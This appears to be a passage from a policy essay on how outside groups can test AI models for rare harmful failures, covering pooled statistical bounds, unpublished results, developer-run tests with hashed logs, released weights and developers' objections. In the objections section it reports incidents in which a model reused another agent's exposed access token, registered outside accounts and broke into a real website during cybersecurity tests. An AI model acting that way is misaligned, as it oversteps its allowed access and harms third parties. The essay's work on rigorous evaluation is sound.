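The pooled bound is valid only if all ten groups test the same model version under the same settings and draw their prompts independently from the same pool. If they all use the same 30,000 prompts and failures depend entirely on the prompt, the bound stays at one group's 1 in 10,000. If the groups share a grader that misses half of all failures, the pooled bound doubles to 1 in 50,000. More groups would lower it, but it would still be twice as high as with a perfect grader.

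Pooling is easier when groups use the same methods. AISI reports that an international network of government AI institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators, partly to make evaluations more comparable. Groups should also tell the provider about a joint test in advance, because several accounts sending similar sensitive requests could look like one customer trying to avoid detection.

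Every group also has to publish its result. If the true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a group with 30,000 samples has a 37% chance of finding no failures, so if 27 groups run the test, about ten will find none. If only those ten publish, a reader who adds up their samples will conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is more than three times that. With all 27 results, the reader would see about 27 failures in 810,000 samples and estimate the rate correctly. Results can go unpublished without anyone lying, because a group might think its single failure was a grader error, or a developer might refuse permission to publish it.

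Registering tests in advance would expose missing results. Each group would publish its planned sample size and reporting deadline. If nine of ten registered groups then report no failures and the tenth reports nothing, a cautious reader can assume that the tenth found at least one. At a failure rate of about 1 in 60,000, there is a 5% chance that at most one of the ten groups finds a failure, so that rate becomes the upper bound. It is about two-thirds higher than the bound would be if all ten groups had reported no failures.

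### Tests run by the developer

A developer could also run an outsider's test on its own computers. The outsider would no longer pay for the samples, and the rate limits and safeguards that apply to customers needn't apply. Such a test could work as follows:

1. The outsider fixes the prompts, settings, sample size and definition of a failure, and publishes a hash of the plan. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it proves what the plan was without revealing the prompts.
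2. The developer fixes the model version and publishes a hash of its weights.
3. The outsider hands over the sealed prompts. The developer runs each one the planned number of times and logs every attempt, including errors and blocked requests.
4. The developer sends back all the replies. The outsider grades them and checks that their number matches the plan.
5. The outsider picks some records at random, and the developer regenerates those replies from the saved random settings while an observer watches.

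Three million reference replies contain about 12 gigabytes of text, so sending all of them is easy. Grading them with a cheap model would cost an outside tester about $3,400, while buying the samples would cost $66,000.

The spot checks in the last step work well against widespread errors. If 1% of the records are false, checking 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a dishonest developer could hide a rare failure by changing very few records. If three of three million replies were harmful and the developer replaced them, a check of 10,000 records would have only a 1% chance of including any of the three. For a 95% chance, the outsider would need to check 63% of the records.

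Sending a hash of each reply to an outside log as soon as the model writes it would stop the developer from changing the reply afterward. The outsider would still have to trust that the software between the model and the log didn't filter the replies, and that the hashed weights were the ones that ran. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its owner can't secretly alter, might eventually reduce this need for trust. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

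Brundage and colleagues use four assurance levels to describe how much an audit relies on the company's word. Only the highest level can rule out serious deception by the company, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. A developer-run test is therefore stronger evidence than a percentage in a system card, but weaker than the same number of samples that an outsider draws through an ordinary account.

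OpenAI has tried a looser version of this arrangement. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it used training to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final training process in response. It also published the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests, so the experts could criticise its choices without independently checking every output.

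When the developer runs the test, it sees the prompts and could train its next model on them. An outsider who wants to test that next model needs new prompts, or at least a promise like the one in the Code.

### Released weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, testers can run it on their own hardware without token prices, rate limits or the risk of a ban. They can also use any method that relies on internal access to reduce the number of samples needed. They still have to pay for computing, which can seriously limit their testing. OpenAI chose outside review over outside testing for gpt-oss partly because few organisations beyond the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to repeat its experiments.

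A bound on the failure rate of a released model applies to a commercial service only if the service runs the same weights with the same settings, system prompt and tools. Even then, it covers only the model, not any filters the service adds. If the company has trained the model further, the old bound no longer holds, because even a little training could add or remove rare failures. The old result can still inform a prior for the new version.

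A bound doesn't carry over to a different closed model, even one of similar ability. Angell and colleagues repeatedly sampled five open models and found that the number of requests that produced a harmful reply varied widely between them.

Open models can still reduce the number of samples a tester needs from a closed one. A tester can use them to check a grader, measure how similar repeated samples are, or see whether a search method finds planted failures. A tester can also use them to find prompts worth trying on the closed model. Suppose a tester sends a million prompts to an open model and finds 200 that sometimes produce a harmful reply. Sending each of those prompts 100 times to Fable 5.2 would cost $440. A harmful reply would prove that Fable can fail in that way. If there were none, the tester would learn little about Fable's overall failure rate, since its failures might come from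 other prompts.

Releasing weights is also irreversible, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A developer is therefore unlikely to release its most dangerous model just so outsiders can test it.

### Developers' objections

Outside tests can cause real harm. OpenAI (2026) describes two incidents from that summer in which its models went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access without explaining how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside services. In the second, a configuration error in tests by the security company Irregular connected models to the internet. The name of a made-up target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site.

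More runs mean more chances for such accidents. If a flawed sandbox lets one run in 5,000 reach a real system, a test of 30,000 runs will cause about six incidents. This risk is a strong reason to require better isolation, monitoring and stopping rules before an evaluator gets a large budget for testing agents, but a much weaker reason to limit tests of single replies, where the model has no tools. After the incidents, OpenAI announced a review of its process for approving internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and said it wanted to keep independent testing rigorous.

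Extra access could also help someone steal a model or its secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge between them. They recommend temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator does, and interfaces that provide measurements without giving access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms.

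The Code lists output rate limits as a way to stop someone from copying unreleased weights through an interface. Such a limit can still allow a large test, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than 80 times as much data as three million reference replies. The replies could help a competitor train its own model, though. A developer worried about this could run the grader on its own servers and release only the counts and the flagged replies, but the outsider would then have to trust the developer's records of the unflagged replies.

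Developers also have limited staff and computing capacity. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that each company could appoint one person to handle evaluators' requests. Single replies need only modest computing capacity. Anthropic's Scale tier lets one customer generate three million reference samples in less than three days. Limited computing capacity is a much stronger objection for agents, because three million runs of 100,000 output tokens each would take about 260 days at the same limit.
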